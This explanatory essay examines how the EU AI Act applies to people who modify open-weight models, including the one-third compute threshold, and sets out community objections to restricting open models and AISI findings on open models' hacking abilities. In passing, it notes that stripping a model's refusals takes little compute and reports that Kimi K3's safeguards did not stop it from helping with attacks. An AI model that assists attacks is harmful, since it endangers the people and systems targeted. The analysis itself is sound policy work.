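The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that trained it. Under guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language or certain other media. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk, must also test them for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights.

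According to the law firm Freshfields, someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes how general or capable the model is, or the systemic risk it poses. The Commission assumes the change is significant if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Tse and colleagues still described the test of significant change in similar terms in November 2026.

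Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.2 × 10²³ calculations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. A hobbyist who trains a LoRA on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, going through them three times, processes 15 million tokens and uses at most 7.2 × 10¹⁷ calculations, about 1/330,000 of the threshold. A home graphics card doing 50 trillion calculations a second would have to train continuously for about 150 years to reach the threshold.

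If the hobbyist can't find or estimate the original figure, the guidelines use 10²³ instead for an ordinary general-purpose model. The threshold would be a third of that, which is still about 46,000 times what the LoRA used. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expected few modifications of any kind to reach the threshold.

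However, computing power is a poor measure of danger. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the biology knowledge missing from their filtered models, they used 305 million tokens, compared with 550 billion in the original training. They would have needed 600 times as many to reach a third of the original amount. Their models were too small to count as general-purpose, but the comparison would be similar for larger ones. Removing a model's refusals can take even less computing, and merging models takes almost none.

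Makers of uncensored models may fall entirely outside the rule, depending on how strictly one reads it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed the one-third computing threshold. Technology's Legal Edge describes the threshold as a general presumption and says each case needs its own assessment. On that reading, a regulator could argue that removing the safeguards from a very powerful model had changed its systemic risk, even if doing so took little computing. This would rarely affect hobbyists, because most models in that category are too large to run at home.

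Laws on the original release can do more because they apply while the developer still controls the weights. But they have limited reach abroad, and many of the most popular local models come from China. Tse and colleagues report that a national standards committee there has asked developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell people about the risks of what they download.

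### The dispute over restriction

Lee and colleagues report that members of r/LocalLLaMA mostly saw little danger in letting everyone adapt models freely, and thought there would always be bad actors, with or without open models. Some suspected that large companies were using safety as an excuse to get rules that would shut out competitors. Others thought companies could prevent regulation by releasing weights, because "enforcement becomes pointless" once everyone has them.

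They also objected to SB-1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, because they thought no developer could provide a "kill switch" for an open model. A developer couldn't shut down every copy in the world, but the final version of the bill required a kill switch only for copies the developer controlled, which answered much of the objection.

Their most practical argument was that bans would make downloading less safe, because people would look for a model on a black market if Hugging Face and GitHub had to drop it. One member said trusting those sites was different from trusting "a random torrent". GGUF files are less dangerous than pirated software, but someone could still alter the weights, and a user would have trouble noticing without a checksum from the developer.

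The argument about bad actors is weaker. Crime would continue without open models, but the models could still make it more common or more serious. This marginal risk can change as models improve. The comments that Lee and colleagues studied all date from before February 2025, when open models could do much less.

In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared open and closed models on hacking tasks. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. For open models released in the first nine months of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. The simulated networks had no staff defending them, so these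 results are better evidence of how the gap is changing than of what the models could do to a well-run company.

The gap between open and closed models could widen again. Two closed models made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI warned that its results didn't show whether open models would match them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in later tests by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model at offensive hacking tasks but still far behind the leading US models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

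None of these models fits on an ordinary home computer. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and needs about 375 GB at four bits per parameter. Tse and colleagues therefore think that the largest open models are mainly at risk of misuse by well-resourced groups. But smaller models eventually gain similar abilities, as Hegghammer's comparison of his home model with older versions of ChatGPT suggests.

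AISI also recognises the benefits of open models, including private use, safety research and freedom from a provider's changes. Defenders can run them too. AISI regards the months between a closed model and its open equivalent as time for defenders to prepare, so a delay has some value even if the weights eventually come out. Tse and colleagues likewise make the decision to release depend partly on how well a society can withstand the harm. A release that would be too dangerous today might be acceptable once people have fixed the weaknesses the model could be used to exploit.
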